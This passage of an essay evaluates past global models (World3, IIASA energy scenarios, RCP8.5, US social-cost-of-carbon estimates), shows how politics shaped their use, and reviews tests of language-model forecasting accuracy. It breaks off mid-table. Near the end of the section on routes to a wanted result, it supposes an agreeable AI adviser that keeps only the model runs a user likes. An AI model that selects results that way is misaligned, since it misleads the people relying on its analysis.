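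Neither has happened as projected. Manufacturing value added per person rose by 18.1 per cent between 2015 and 2025, according to the United Nations' *Industry, innovation and infrastructure*. It fell by 16.7 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean, but World3 models only the world as a whole. World industrial production was still growing in the first quarter of 2026, according to Gweder and Silungwe's *Global Industrial Production Picked Up in 2026Q1* (2026) for the International Monetary Fund. Death rates rose during the Covid pandemic, but life expectancy then recovered to 73.3 years in 2024, according to Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024). World population passed eight billion in 2022, well above the standard run's peak.

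Defenders can fairly reply that the 1972 team never meant its graphs to give dates, but that doesn't support Turner's argument that the close match with the data increased confidence in the model. If agreement up to 2010 counts in favour of the standard run, disagreement after 2015 has to count against it. The disagreement counts less against World3 itself, because other runs of the same model peak later.

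### Four scenarios with nearly the same past

The next check included one of those later-peaking runs. Branderhorst's Harvard master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020), compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3 with data on ten variables. She published it as a journal article in 2021 under the name Gaya Herrington. A scenario counted as a closest fit if no other came nearer and if it met limits on both its error and its rate of change. Tied scenarios all counted, and no scenario met the limits for two of the variables.

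| Scenario | What happens this century | Times among the closest fits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Doubled resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilised world | Welfare stays high | 3 |

Branderhorst had expected the standard run to fit best, but reported that it did not. She also explained that the ranking means little because the scenarios diverge significantly only after 2020, so one or two more years of data could change the order. For resources and pollution, the two possible causes of collapse, the four curves had hardly separated. She also made an exception when scoring industrial output, accepting two scenarios whose rates of change were off by 62 and 64 per cent, although her limit was 50. Without it, the doubled-resources and technology scenarios would each have lost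 a point.

She called the close fit of all four scenarios a testament to World3's accuracy. The fit does support the part of the model they share, its account of growth up to about 2020. But one of the four ends with high welfare and two end in collapse, so data that fit all four can't be used to predict which outcome is coming. The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth model* reports the same close fit with all four and nevertheless describes the model as "still prescient". A reader could easily take that to mean the evidence supports collapse.

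### Fitting the model to the record

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted 35 of World3's parameters so that its output would better match eight data series. Their program tried 60 values for one parameter, kept the best, did the same for the next, and repeated the cycle. The overall error fell from 0.332 in the standard run to 0.272. In the recalibrated run, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

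The improvement was uneven. The errors for industrial output and pollution fell by more than 40 per cent, but the error for human welfare doubled, and the fit for food and resources got slightly worse. Some of the fitted values are also hard to believe. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to more than 110. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75 to 102 per cent, which is impossible. The program allowed such values if they reduced the total error.

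Nebel and colleagues warned that their model is valid only while the curves are rising, because a collapse would change the social and economic relationships it represents. They also said that the timing of the peak was unreliable. That warning is hard to reconcile with the six-year window they gave for the collapse.

The physicist's approach of checking again with newer data has so far appeared only on a blog. Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, reproduced the recalibrated run and noted that it projected a slump in industrial output by 2025 that had not happened. He suspected that the pandemic had distorted the data used for the fit. He then raised the initial stock of resources from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion units, the value at which the model's industrial output best matched world motor vehicle production. This change moved the peak to about the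 present.

Updating a parameter when new data arrive is ordinary calibration, and Warm was open about what he changed. But he adjusted one constant to fit a single industry, which he used to represent all industrial output. If production keeps rising, someone can raise the constant again. His estimate that probably no more than about 1.8 trillion units exist limits how often this can happen, though he was unsure whether his tonnes of fuel and the model's resource units measure the same thing.

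### Why several good fits are a problem

Costa-Alves and colleagues carried out the most thorough calibration in June 2026, fitting 54 constants to 22 data series for 1960 to 2020. An optimiser changes the constants step by step until the error stops falling, so it can stop at a combination that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. To reduce this risk, they ran it from fifteen scattered starting points. The best result had an error of 0.803, measured on a different scale from Nebel's. A search that started from World3's original constants did almost as well, with an error of 0.826.

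They took this as a sign that the original constants were already a good starting point. It also showed that there are several local optima, meaning separate combinations of constants that each fit the data better than any similar combination. When such combinations fit almost equally well, we can't tell from the data which is right, and they may lead to different projections. For example, one model of a town might have a birth rate of 7 per cent and a death rate of 5, and another might have rates of 4 and 2. Both reproduce a population growing by 2 per cent a year. If a policy then halves the birth rate, the town shrinks by 1.5 per cent a year in the first model and stays the same size in the second. Separate records of births and deaths would show which model is right. Such records exist for the world too, but not for many of World3's other constants.

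The most important example is the effect of pollution on death rates. Costa-Alves and colleagues could not estimate it because pollution had stayed below the level at which it starts to affect death rates in the model. The sixty years of data therefore provide no evidence of how deadly the pollution collapse would be.

The calibration also exposed problems that no choice of constants could fix. One was that, after 2000, industrial output per head grew more slowly in the model than output per worker did in reality. The paper attributes this partly to the model's lack of productivity growth, which Nordhaus had criticised.

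The other problem was that proved reserves of fuel grew over the period, while World3's single stock of resources can only shrink. This is weaker evidence against the model than it appears, because proved reserves include only the deposits that companies have found and can extract profitably, so they can grow while the total in the ground falls. Turner drew this distinction in 2008 and used estimates of the total. Costa-Alves and colleagues left resources out of the fit and set the initial stock from proved reserves, which probably makes it too small. *Understanding Global Systems Today*, an earlier calibration to data for 1995 to 2012, did not assess overshoot, on the grounds that accurate data on physical limits do not exist.

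### Energy: the right total and the wrong fuels

The energy scenarios that IIASA published in 1981 ran to 2030, so most of the period they cover has passed. *Energy in a Finite World* put world energy use in 2030 at 22.4 terawatt-years in the low scenario and 35.7 in the high one. The low scenario came close and the high one was far too high, since the world used about 20 in 2024 and recent projections by the International Energy Agency (IEA) for 2030 are only a little higher.

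It was much less accurate about where the energy would come from. In the low scenario, nuclear power supplies 5.2 terawatt-years of heat in 2030, most of it from fast breeder reactors. Today's reactors supply about 1, and only a handful are fast reactors. As with World3's population, the total was good despite errors in its parts. The scenario would have worked reasonably well for planning total supply, but a government that used it to decide whether to build breeders would have wasted a great deal of money.

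Later models made the opposite mistake with solar power. In 2009 the IEA projected that the world would have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of solar costs from IAMs for the years 2010 to 2020. The projected fall in costs averaged 2.6 per cent a year, and no projection exceeded 6 per cent. Costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate gives a total fall of 23 per cent, while the actual rate gives 80 per cent.

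Many modellers had set a minimum cost for solar power and a maximum rate at which it could expand. The two settings reinforce each other, because solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. If costs fall by 20 per cent each time total capacity doubles, one doubling in a decade lowers them by 20 per cent, and five doublings lower them by 67 per cent. A model with a tight limit on growth therefore keeps solar power expensive, and the high cost then seems to justify the small amount of solar power in the results. Keepin had found thirty years earlier that yearly limits dominated IIASA's results in the same way.

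### RCP8.5 and the difference between physics and economics

An error about clean energy also affects projections of emissions. RCP8.5 is a scenario in which greenhouse gases and other human influences trap an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square metre by 2100. A team at IIASA built it with a later version of MESSAGE, assuming about 12 billion people, slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. The researchers who selected it wanted a case near the top of the published range, but many later studies of climate damage called it "business as usual".

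Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, argued that the RCP8.5 emissions scenario had become increasingly implausible because it required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) replied in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* that total CO2 emissions since 2005 were within 1 per cent of the scenario's. Hausfather and Peters answered that this match depended on emissions from land use, which made up for a growing gap in emissions from fossil fuels.

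That gap has since widened. Emissions from fuel and industry reached a record 38.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the United Nations, compared with about 46 billion in RCP8.5. A team led by Detlef van Vuuren left emissions as high as RCP8.5's out of the newest set of scenarios for climate models, judging them implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends in emissions.

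There are still reasons to study such a scenario. Warming could release more carbon from soils and forests than expected, so greenhouse gas concentrations could end up higher than emissions alone would suggest. A strong signal also makes it easier to see how the climate responds. But neither reason justifies presenting the scenario's projected damages as what will happen without new policies.

None of this shows that the physical climate models were wrong, because they calculate how much the planet warms for a given amount of greenhouse gas, while the economic and energy models estimate how much gas people will emit. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, from models published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten agreed with it, and the number rose to 14 after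 adjusting for the difference between the assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences. For example, a well-known 1988 projection by James Hansen's group showed the planet warming about 50 per cent too fast, largely because it overestimated future levels of methane and of the gases that the Montreal Protocol later restricted.

Several of the physical climate models prepared for the IPCC's 2021 report projected more warming than other evidence supported, and the IPCC adjusted its projections to allow for this. But physical models still have a much better record than models of energy and the economy. Physicists can test in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and that property won't change by 2100, whereas the cost of a solar panel depends on what governments and manufacturers decide, sometimes in response to the projections themselves.

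### Saying in advance what would count against a scenario

People still disagree about whether RCP8.5 was a mistake. Critics say it was never likely, while defenders can say it described a world without climate policy and governments then adopted some. Both accounts fit what happened because the scenario's conditions did not hold. Defenders of World3 can likewise explain a missed peak by saying the resource stock was larger than the model assumed.

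Hausfather, Drake and colleagues showed how to deal with part of this problem by replacing the assumed conditions with the actual ones and checking what the model itself had got wrong. Energy modellers could do the same by keeping a working copy of each model, entering the policies and fuel prices that followed, and seeing whether it produces the fall in solar costs. This would be less useful for World3, which calculates almost everything internally and so has few outside conditions to correct.

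World3's defenders would have to commit themselves beforehand. They could name the data series, date and size of error that they would accept as a failure, and the evidence that would justify changing a parameter afterwards. For example, someone who expects resource depletion to end industrial growth by 2030 could agree now that continued growth in manufacturing output per head through 2035 would count against the model. They could also agree that only new geological evidence would justify a larger resource stock, not just the fact that the predicted date had passed.

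## How governments and the IPCC used the models, and how results were fitted to demands

Officials could not wait decades to see which projections proved accurate, so they used the models while experts were still arguing about them. Their requests influenced the results. This influence was weakest for *The Limits to Growth*, because no government had asked for it.

### A bestseller published before its equations

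The Club of Rome commissioned the study, and early presentations to scientists and United Nations officials had a mixed reception. Atkisson describes what happened next in *When Worlds Collapse*, drawing partly on interviews with the modellers, whom he admires. Donella Meadows decided that the public needed a short book about growth and limits, and she wanted to leave out the computer model. Her co-authors disagreed, and the model stayed in and caught the public's imagination more than anything else in the book.

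The American publisher arranged to give a copy to every member of Congress, state governor and ambassador to the United Nations. Meadows and colleagues launched the book at the Smithsonian Institution on 2 March 1972, in front of ambassadors, a cabinet secretary and the president of the National Academy of Sciences. By then somebody had leaked an early manuscript to *Time*, which ran a grim article about it.

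The press reported the scenarios as predictions. The Chicago Sun Times ran the headline "Mankind warned to curb growth or face catastrophe". The Village Voice told readers that after about 1985 it would be too late to prevent collapse, and *Time* reported that growth had to stop "cold" between 1975 and 1990. A Washington Post columnist called the computer primitive but thought it seemed "able to grasp more than we do". Russell Baker, a humorist at the New York Times, found it depressing that people were relying on a mathematical model for news of doomsday without knowing what such a model was. They had little chance to find out, because the technical report did not appear for another two years.

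Many economists were hostile. Wilfred Beckerman devoted his inaugural lecture at University College London to attacking Meadows and colleagues, calling their book "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense". Walter Hecox argued in 1976 that publishing the popular version first had weakened the work's scientific influence.

Henry Wallich, an economist at Yale, made a more careful case in a debate with Dennis Meadows. According to Atkisson, Wallich agreed that growth could not continue at its present rate forever, but expected it to level off without a collapse. He said that stopping it early would condemn billions to permanent poverty. Whether growth levels off or overshoots depends largely on the delays in the model, which few people outside the team could examine in 1972.

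Forrester advised Congress to slow population growth by curbing investment in industry and food. This was harsher than anything in the headlines, and Congress did not do it. Curbing industry slows population growth only if people have more children as they grow richer, as in World2. In World3 they have fewer, so curbing industry could make the population grow faster. The advice also involved an ethical choice, because some people then alive would have had less to eat so that fewer would die later. Brian Hayes wrote in American Scientist that the advice might have been wise, but that anyone using a model to justify something so painful would have to meet a very high standard of rigour.

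The book sold ten million copies, yet governments went on pursuing economic growth. Atkisson blames critics who persuaded the public that the book had made failed predictions. Elliot Richardson, the cabinet secretary at the launch, said at the time that people's minds were "unprepared to accept the political leadership that these conclusions would compel". Both explanations are plausible, but it also mattered that no single government could hold the world's industrial capital constant, as the book proposed. The social cost of carbon was much easier to use, because officials could put it into calculations they already had to make.

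### How American officials put a price on carbon

US agencies must weigh a proposed regulation's costs against its benefits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to include a value for carbon dioxide in this comparison after a 2008 federal court ruling on fuel-efficiency standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025).

At first, each US agency chose its own value for the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) describes a fuel-economy rule that used two values at once, $2 for harm inside the United States and $33 for harm worldwide. The Obama administration formed the working group in 2009 to agree on common values. As a stopgap, the group took estimates of $5 and $33 from published models and used their midpoint, $19, as its central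 value.

For its 2010 estimates, the group ran DICE and two other benefit-cost IAMs, PAGE and FUND, and gave them equal weight. Officials specified the discount rates, the paths of economic growth and emissions, and a probability distribution for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. They left everything else, including the damage functions, to the models' developers. For emissions in 2010, the average results were $5 at a discount rate of 5 per cent, $21 at 3 per cent and $35 at 2.5 per cent. The group added a fourth value, $65, to represent unexpectedly severe warming. This was the 95th percentile of the results at the 3 per cent rate. The group called the estimates provisional and stressed the importance of considering the full range, but it also named $21 as the central value.

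Later administrations changed both the models and the settings:

| Year of estimate | Value of one tonne | Discount rate | Harm counted | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $50 | 2.5% | Worldwide | First common estimates |
| 2013 | $75 | 2.5% | Worldwide | Newer versions of the same three models |
| 2019 | $1 to $8 | 7% and 3% | United States only | Harm abroad left out, higher discount rate added |
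| 2021 | $89 | 2.5% | Worldwide | Earlier estimates restored and adjusted for inflation |
| 2023 | $140 | 2.5% | Worldwide | New research and a new discounting method |
| 2023 | $380 | 1.5% | Worldwide | Same method with a lower rate |
| 2025 | None | None | United States only, where the law requires analysis | Common value abolished |

The values are for emissions in 2030, except the 2019 values, which come from a rule on power plants. The 2010 and 2013 values are in 2007 dollars, the 2019 values are in 2016 dollars, and the later ones are in 2020 dollars.

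### Repairs to the equations

In 2013 officials kept all their own settings and only replaced the models with newer versions, but the social cost of carbon for emissions in 2020, at a discount rate of 3 per cent, rose from $26 to $43. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2013) attributes the rise to changes in the models, such as separate calculations of damage from rising seas in DICE and PAGE and slower absorption of carbon by the oceans in DICE.

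Part of the increase came from correcting equations. A warmer world spends less on heating, and in some runs of the old version of FUND these savings could grow without limit as temperatures rose. The new version capped them at about twice the savings from the first degree of warming, and that change alone explained a significant part of the increase in FUND's estimate. The old version also calculated some of the harm to farming by dividing one random number by another. When the divisor was close to zero, the result could be enormous, and when it was negative, harm could turn into benefit.

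The official values had depended on these equations for three years. An analyst who tried every discount rate in the 2010 document would not have noticed either problem, because both were in a model that officials had chosen not to change.

### New science or new settings

The first Trump administration disbanded the working group in 2017 and withdrew its estimates. The EPA then produced its own with similar models, but counted only harm inside the United States and added a discount rate of 7 per cent. At a rate of 3 per cent, the EPA's estimate was $8, compared with the working group's $43 for 2020. Leaving out harm abroad therefore accounts for most of the fall.

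The Congressional Research Service sets out both sides of that choice. Supporters of a domestic value argue that federal analysis should focus on effects within the country, and they doubt that other countries will fully match American cuts. Opponents reply that damage abroad can also hurt Americans, and that counting it may encourage other governments to do the same. If a tonne of emissions does $10 of harm in each of ten countries, a government that counts only its own $10 will refuse to spend $50 to prevent it. But if all ten governments each spent $50 to prevent a tonne, every country would avoid $100 of harm. The argument for a worldwide value is strong if other governments reciprocate. Otherwise, it depends on how much a government thinks it owes foreigners.

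The Biden administration revived the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases, which issued "interim estimates" in its *Technical Support Document* (2021). Two years later the EPA published new values based on more recent research. For emissions in 2030, at a discount rate of 2.5 per cent and in 2020 dollars, the estimate rose from $89 to $140. This 57 per cent increase is the best available measure of the new science's effect, though it probably also reflects the EPA's simultaneous change in discounting method.

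New research and methods raised the value from $89 to $140, a factor of about 1.6. Reducing the discount rate from 2.5 to 1.5 per cent then raised it to $380, a further factor of 2.7. The discount rate, which reflects an ethical view of future generations, thus had a larger effect than over a decade of research on climate damage.

News reports could not easily convey this. The journalist Lisa Friedman gave the figures as $42 under Obama, less than $5 in Trump's first term and $190 under Biden. Readers who saw only those numbers might have thought scientists had changed their minds twice.

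The differences were large enough to reverse decisions. If a rule prevented a million tonnes of emissions in 2030 at a cost of $100 million, its climate benefits would be worth at most $8 million at the 2019 values, $89 million at the 2021 value and $140 million at the lowest of the 2023 values. The benefits would exceed the cost only at the 2023 values. The Congressional Research Service reports that the first Trump administration's low values played a role in repealing or revising several earlier rules.

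Each incoming administration moved the number in the direction that suited its policies, which looks like tuning to a wanted result. But each could also cite guidance that others had written for other reasons. Trump's officials followed a 2003 White House circular, which recommended discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent and a focus on domestic effects. Biden's officials followed a 2017 National Academies report, which had found the circular inadequate for effects that last many decades. Showing that either group tuned the number would require knowing whether it would have accepted the same guidance if that guidance had moved the number the other way.

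### The official position in 2026

On the first day of his second term, President Trump signed an executive order that abolished the working group again and withdrew its estimates. On 5 May 2025, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued detailed instructions in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025). He told agencies that the government no longer maintained a uniform value for harm from greenhouse gases. They were to consider emissions only where a statute plainly required it, and then to do the minimum and look only at domestic effects. Even if a court required them to count tonnes of emissions, they should not convert the total into dollars.

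Clark expected the circumstances requiring a dollar value to be "few to none". If a value was required, agencies were to follow the 2003 circular as far as the law permitted. These instructions still appear to be in force in late 2026. Because they are executive policy, not an act of Congress, another president could reverse them, as presidents reversed earlier policies in 2017, 2021 and 2025. They do not bind the state governments that use such values in their own rules.

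Clark argued that the estimates were so uncertain that they would mislead the public, especially when officials compared them with more concrete costs. Pindyck had also complained of illusory precision, but he wanted to replace the models with expert estimates. If an agency uses no value at all, it counts what a rule costs industry but no benefit to the climate. In a dollar comparison, this has the same effect as a value of zero, which is more precise than any of the estimates Clark rejected. Clark also listed doubt about whether human emissions were changing the climate at all, although that is much better established than the economics.

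A separate decision has left fewer rules in which a carbon value could matter. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health, which had been a legal basis for limiting them. Guillén and Chemnick (2026) report in *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* that the agency relied on legal arguments and did not attack the science. Massachusetts, California and others challenged the repeal in March, and the case was still pending on 19 November, according to Jones (2026) in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*. A victory for the states could restore the finding, but it would not by itself bring back an official value for carbon.

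### How carbon removal entered the 1.5°C pathways

American officials wanted a number for a calculation, but the governments that adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 had already agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5°C and wanted to know how to do it. They invited the IPCC to report on the question, and it published its report in 2018.

Detlef van Vuuren, who leads the Dutch team behind the process-based model IMAGE, described the modellers' part in the Carbon Brief interview *Prof Detlef van Vuuren*. Around 2010, his field began to include "negative emissions", meaning methods that take carbon dioxide out of the air. The best known is bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, power stations burn them, and operators capture the gas and store it underground. Van Vuuren said this option made 1.5°C scenarios much less difficult to achieve.

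Because a carbon budget covers the whole century, a model that can remove carbon dioxide from the air in 2080 can allow more emissions in 2030. Discounting also makes the later removal look cheap. If removing a tonne sixty years from now costs $300, its present value at a discount rate of 5 per cent is about $16. A model that minimises total cost will select that removal over a cut that costs $50 today, provided that the modellers assume the technology will work.

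Van Vuuren's group first wanted to show that the climate targets were possible. He then began to worry about whether the world could achieve so much carbon removal. In 2017 and 2018 he and his colleagues published a warning about relying on removal, and a set of scenarios that kept it as low as they could through measures such as more renewable energy and changes in diet.

### Who adjusted to whom

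*Anticipating futures through models* (van Beek, Hajer and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs how IAMs have become so prominent since 1970, using published literature, a quantitative analysis of documents and semi-structured interviews. An article from Utrecht University, where Lisette van Beek is a researcher, *Why are models so widely used in climate policy?*, describes IAMs as uniquely able to explore how society and the climate affect each other, but limited in representing social and cultural change. It also mentions other ways to explore the future, such as games and speculative design.

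Van Beek and colleagues examined the exchanges between modellers and policymakers around the IPCC's 1.5°C report. They found that the 1.5°C goal gained support gradually through these exchanges, a process they call "political calibration". The goal gave modellers a reason to look for pathways, and the published pathways made the goal look attainable.

The process strained the modellers' sense of what was realistic and created two other dilemmas for them. They wanted to widen the range of options but knew that some might be politically sensitive. They also wanted to offer clear, simple stories without telling governments what to do. The study concludes that these findings cast doubt on the political neutrality of IAMs and recommends that modellers work with a wider range of people.

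A study of this kind can show how the two groups influenced each other, but not whether governments would have kept the 1.5°C goal if the models had produced no scenario that met it. Van Vuuren co-wrote the study and is one of the modellers it examines. His involvement gave the team inside knowledge and makes the criticism of the models' neutrality more credible, since he had little to gain from it.

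Critics think the adjustment went too far. *Politics of anticipation* argues that the IPCC has a "world-making" power, because its pathways present some futures as achievable and give them political force. The paper's main example is BECCS, which it calls speculative. On this view, carbon removal became part of the plan before anyone had shown that it could work on the scale the pathways needed. A government could then endorse 1.5°C and cite the pathways as evidence that the goal was feasible, even though the modellers had assumed large-scale removal in order to reach it.

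Van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that models have to consider removal because it is a real option, and that the need for so much of it is the fault of governments that failed to act. He supported this with a short calculation. The world can emit perhaps another 100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and stay within 1.5°C, and it emits about 40 billion a year. Suppose that emissions stay level for five years and then fall steadily to zero over the next twenty:

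5 × 40 + 20 × 20 = 600 billion tonnes

That is 500 billion tonnes too much. Removing it over the following fifty years would take 10 billion tonnes a year, a quarter of what the world now emits.

The calculation shows that anyone who still wants to limit warming to 1.5°C at the end of the century has to assume carbon removal on a huge scale. It does not show that this is possible, and it does not answer the criticism of what modellers did around 2010, when the remaining budget was larger. They could have reported that 1.5°C depended on an unproven technology and left governments to decide whether the goal still made sense. The published scenarios did include the information. But van Vuuren agrees that people who look only at the emissions curve can misread it, and that modellers should show more clearly what happens without removal.

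He has a stronger reply to the charge that the models gave governments an excuse for delay. Even with removal, the 1.5°C pathways in the IPCC's latest assessment required emissions to be 43 per cent lower by 2030. Following those pathways would already have meant deep cuts, and governments have cut far less. A politician could still have used the promise of later removal to justify smaller cuts now, but only by ignoring the first decade of the same pathway. Neither side can show what governments would have done if the models had left removal out.

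### Four routes to a wanted result

These histories and the IIASA energy study suggest four ways a model can end up producing the answer somebody wants. Modellers or their clients can choose the inputs, the equations, the runs they publish or the questions they ask. They can do any of these on purpose, but none requires bad faith.

The most familiar way to fit a model's results to a demand is to choose its inputs, such as the discount rate. This can happen even when every choice is honest. Suppose a model contains ten mistakes, five that make a policy look too good and five that make it look too bad. Officials who favour the policy see a disappointing result, look for errors and correct the five that make it look too bad. When the result improves, they stop looking. Each correction is right, but the final number is biased because the other five mistakes remain. Outsiders can detect the bias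 by re-running the model if they have the inputs and know which ones are doubtful.

A choice of equations is harder to find than a choice of numbers, because changing the numbers will not reveal it. Somebody has to run a version without the disputed equation, as van Vuuren's group partly did when it kept carbon removal to a minimum. Modellers had a good reason to add carbon removal, since they could not study an option that their models did not contain. FUND's unlimited savings on heating were probably an oversight.

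Selecting runs can distort the evidence even if every published run is sound. Suppose ten teams look for a pathway to 1.5°C. Four find one, at an average cost of 3 per cent of world output, and the other six teams' models cannot meet the target at any price. A failed search produces no pathway to submit, so readers see an average cost of 3 per cent and no sign of the six failures, even though nobody has hidden anything. It is different if modellers withhold a completed run because it contradicts their advice and let readers believe they have seen everything, which is harder to do innocently than any other way of reaching a wanted result.

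Readers also select runs, as researchers did when they called RCP8.5, the most alarming scenario, "business as usual" and treated it as the expected one. When modellers stopped using it in 2026, President Trump declared it "wrong, wrong, wrong". Van Vuuren answered that it had always represented a future with low probability and high impact. A country that builds sea defences needs to consider such a scenario, and doing so is not a mistake just because the world follows a different path.

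Policymakers and modellers can both be entirely honest when a question is likely to produce an answer they welcome. Van Vuuren recalled that a few years ago policymakers asked, "Can we achieve 1.5?" A model that searches for the cheapest route to a target is well suited to producing a yes. He observed that a least-cost pathway "sounds very objective", because the modeller does not seem to be making choices. But while researchers concentrated on whether the target could be met, they gave less attention to who should pay, and he says the literature is only now catching up.

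One remedy is to involve more kinds of users. *Climate policy models need to get real about people* (Peng, Iyer and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) proposed replacing all-purpose IAMs with models designed for particular decision makers, who would help formulate the problems from the start. The paper pointed to France, where a planned fuel tax increase helped set off mass protests in 2018 and the government retreated. A model that showed who would lose from the tax could have been more useful to ministers than one that showed only its effect on emissions.

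This would make models more relevant, but it would also give the client more control over what they leave out. Peng and colleagues rated possible improvements by usefulness and ease of building, and found the quality of government difficult to put into equations. A model may therefore be unable to assess whether a ministry is competent to carry out a plan, a question its minister may prefer to avoid.

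AI changes how easily people can take some of these routes. A user can have an AI adviser run a model a thousand times in an afternoon and keep the ten results he likes. If the adviser tends to agree with him, it may choose them for him. The same system could also log every run, including the failures, which few human teams have published. Van Vuuren expects models built with AI to compete with IAMs soon, and thinks the biggest challenge will be explaining what they do. Even a full explanation and a complete log would show only how the adviser answered the questions it received. To find questions nobody asked, a reviewer would have to talk to people who stand to lose from the policy and put their questions to the same model.

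## Tests of AI forecasts and AI-run simulations

Researchers can score a language model's probability for next month's election within weeks, whereas people can argue for decades about whether World3 was right. Thousands of such forecasts have been scored, so there is now good evidence on how accurate AI systems are over short periods and whether they overstate their certainty. There is less evidence on AI simulations of people, and it is harder to interpret.

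### Scoring a probability

Suppose an AI adviser gives each of ten events a 90 per cent chance, and seven of them happen. It gives ten other events a 60 per cent chance, and six of them happen. Its 60s are well calibrated, meaning that the events happen as often as it predicted, but its 90s are overconfident. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, giving more weight to groups that contain more forecasts:

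10/20 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 10/20 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

A perfect score is zero, but the adviser could also have scored zero by giving every event a 65 per cent chance, the share of events that happened. Those forecasts would not have shown which events were likelier. Researchers therefore also use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The adviser scores 0.245, worse than the 0.228 it would have scored by giving 65 per cent every time. It could tell which events were likelier, but its overconfidence outweighed that advantage.

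Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American market where people bet on future events. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a calibration error of 0.120. It gave 20 events a chance above 90 per cent, and 70 per cent of them happened. It gave 36 events a chance below 10 per cent, and 19 per cent of those happened. Its Brier score was 0.227, slightly better than the 0.24 it would have got by always answering 40 per cent.

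Nel reports much larger calibration errors for the other four models, but those figures are doubtful. He asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50 only once. If its numbers were probabilities of "yes", it favoured "yes" almost every time and should have been right about 40 per cent of the time, the share of questions that resolved "yes". It was right 65 per cent of the time, so it probably gave its confidence in whichever answer it chose.

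Models can also be overconfident about their own abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. The estimates averaged 62 per cent, which implies about 54 successes, but it settled nine. Its ranking was much better than its probabilities. It settled three of the eight conjectures it rated between 80 and 89 per cent, and two of the 42 it rated between 50 and 59. A ministry with a similar adviser could use the ranking to decide which projects to try first, but a budget based on the probabilities would be badly wrong.

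### Level with the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, in an early round. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with them by July 2026. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

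Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the result. But the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that its comparison gets less reliable as the human forecasts age.

A tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts, because professionals and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI systems were about level, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points a question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the professionals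 each beat every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

Good Judgment's other main objection was that the AI systems might be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August had demonstrably beaten the price it was shown. The superforecasters' combined forecast hadn't either, so this result doesn't show that the AI systems are worse than people. But it matters for long-term policy, because no market offers a price for the effect of a carbon tax in 2060.

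Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, removed this help by giving six models 3,000 questions from the betting market Polymarket without prices or web search. On events after the models' training data ended, four versions of Claude had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always answering with the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored 0.216, so the models improved on that by only 11 to 15 per cent. Newer versions did no better than older ones. All four date from around 2025, and web search would probably have helped them.

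Li and colleagues also found that the models tended to make their largest errors on the same events, especially events after their training data ended. Agreement among four of them is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The same was true of agreement among the climate models that shared DICE's damage function.

### Where stronger models forecast worse

The dispute over World3 was about whether growth would continue or break. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested 29 language models on series of numbers in which that was the main uncertainty. Given the early part of each series, the models forecast a range for a later value, including a high estimate meant to have a 90 per cent chance of being above the outcome.

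Merrill and colleagues then ranked the models by general capability and by the accuracy of their ranges. A correlation of +1 between the two rankings would mean that stronger models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse.

| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, nearest date | +0.67 |
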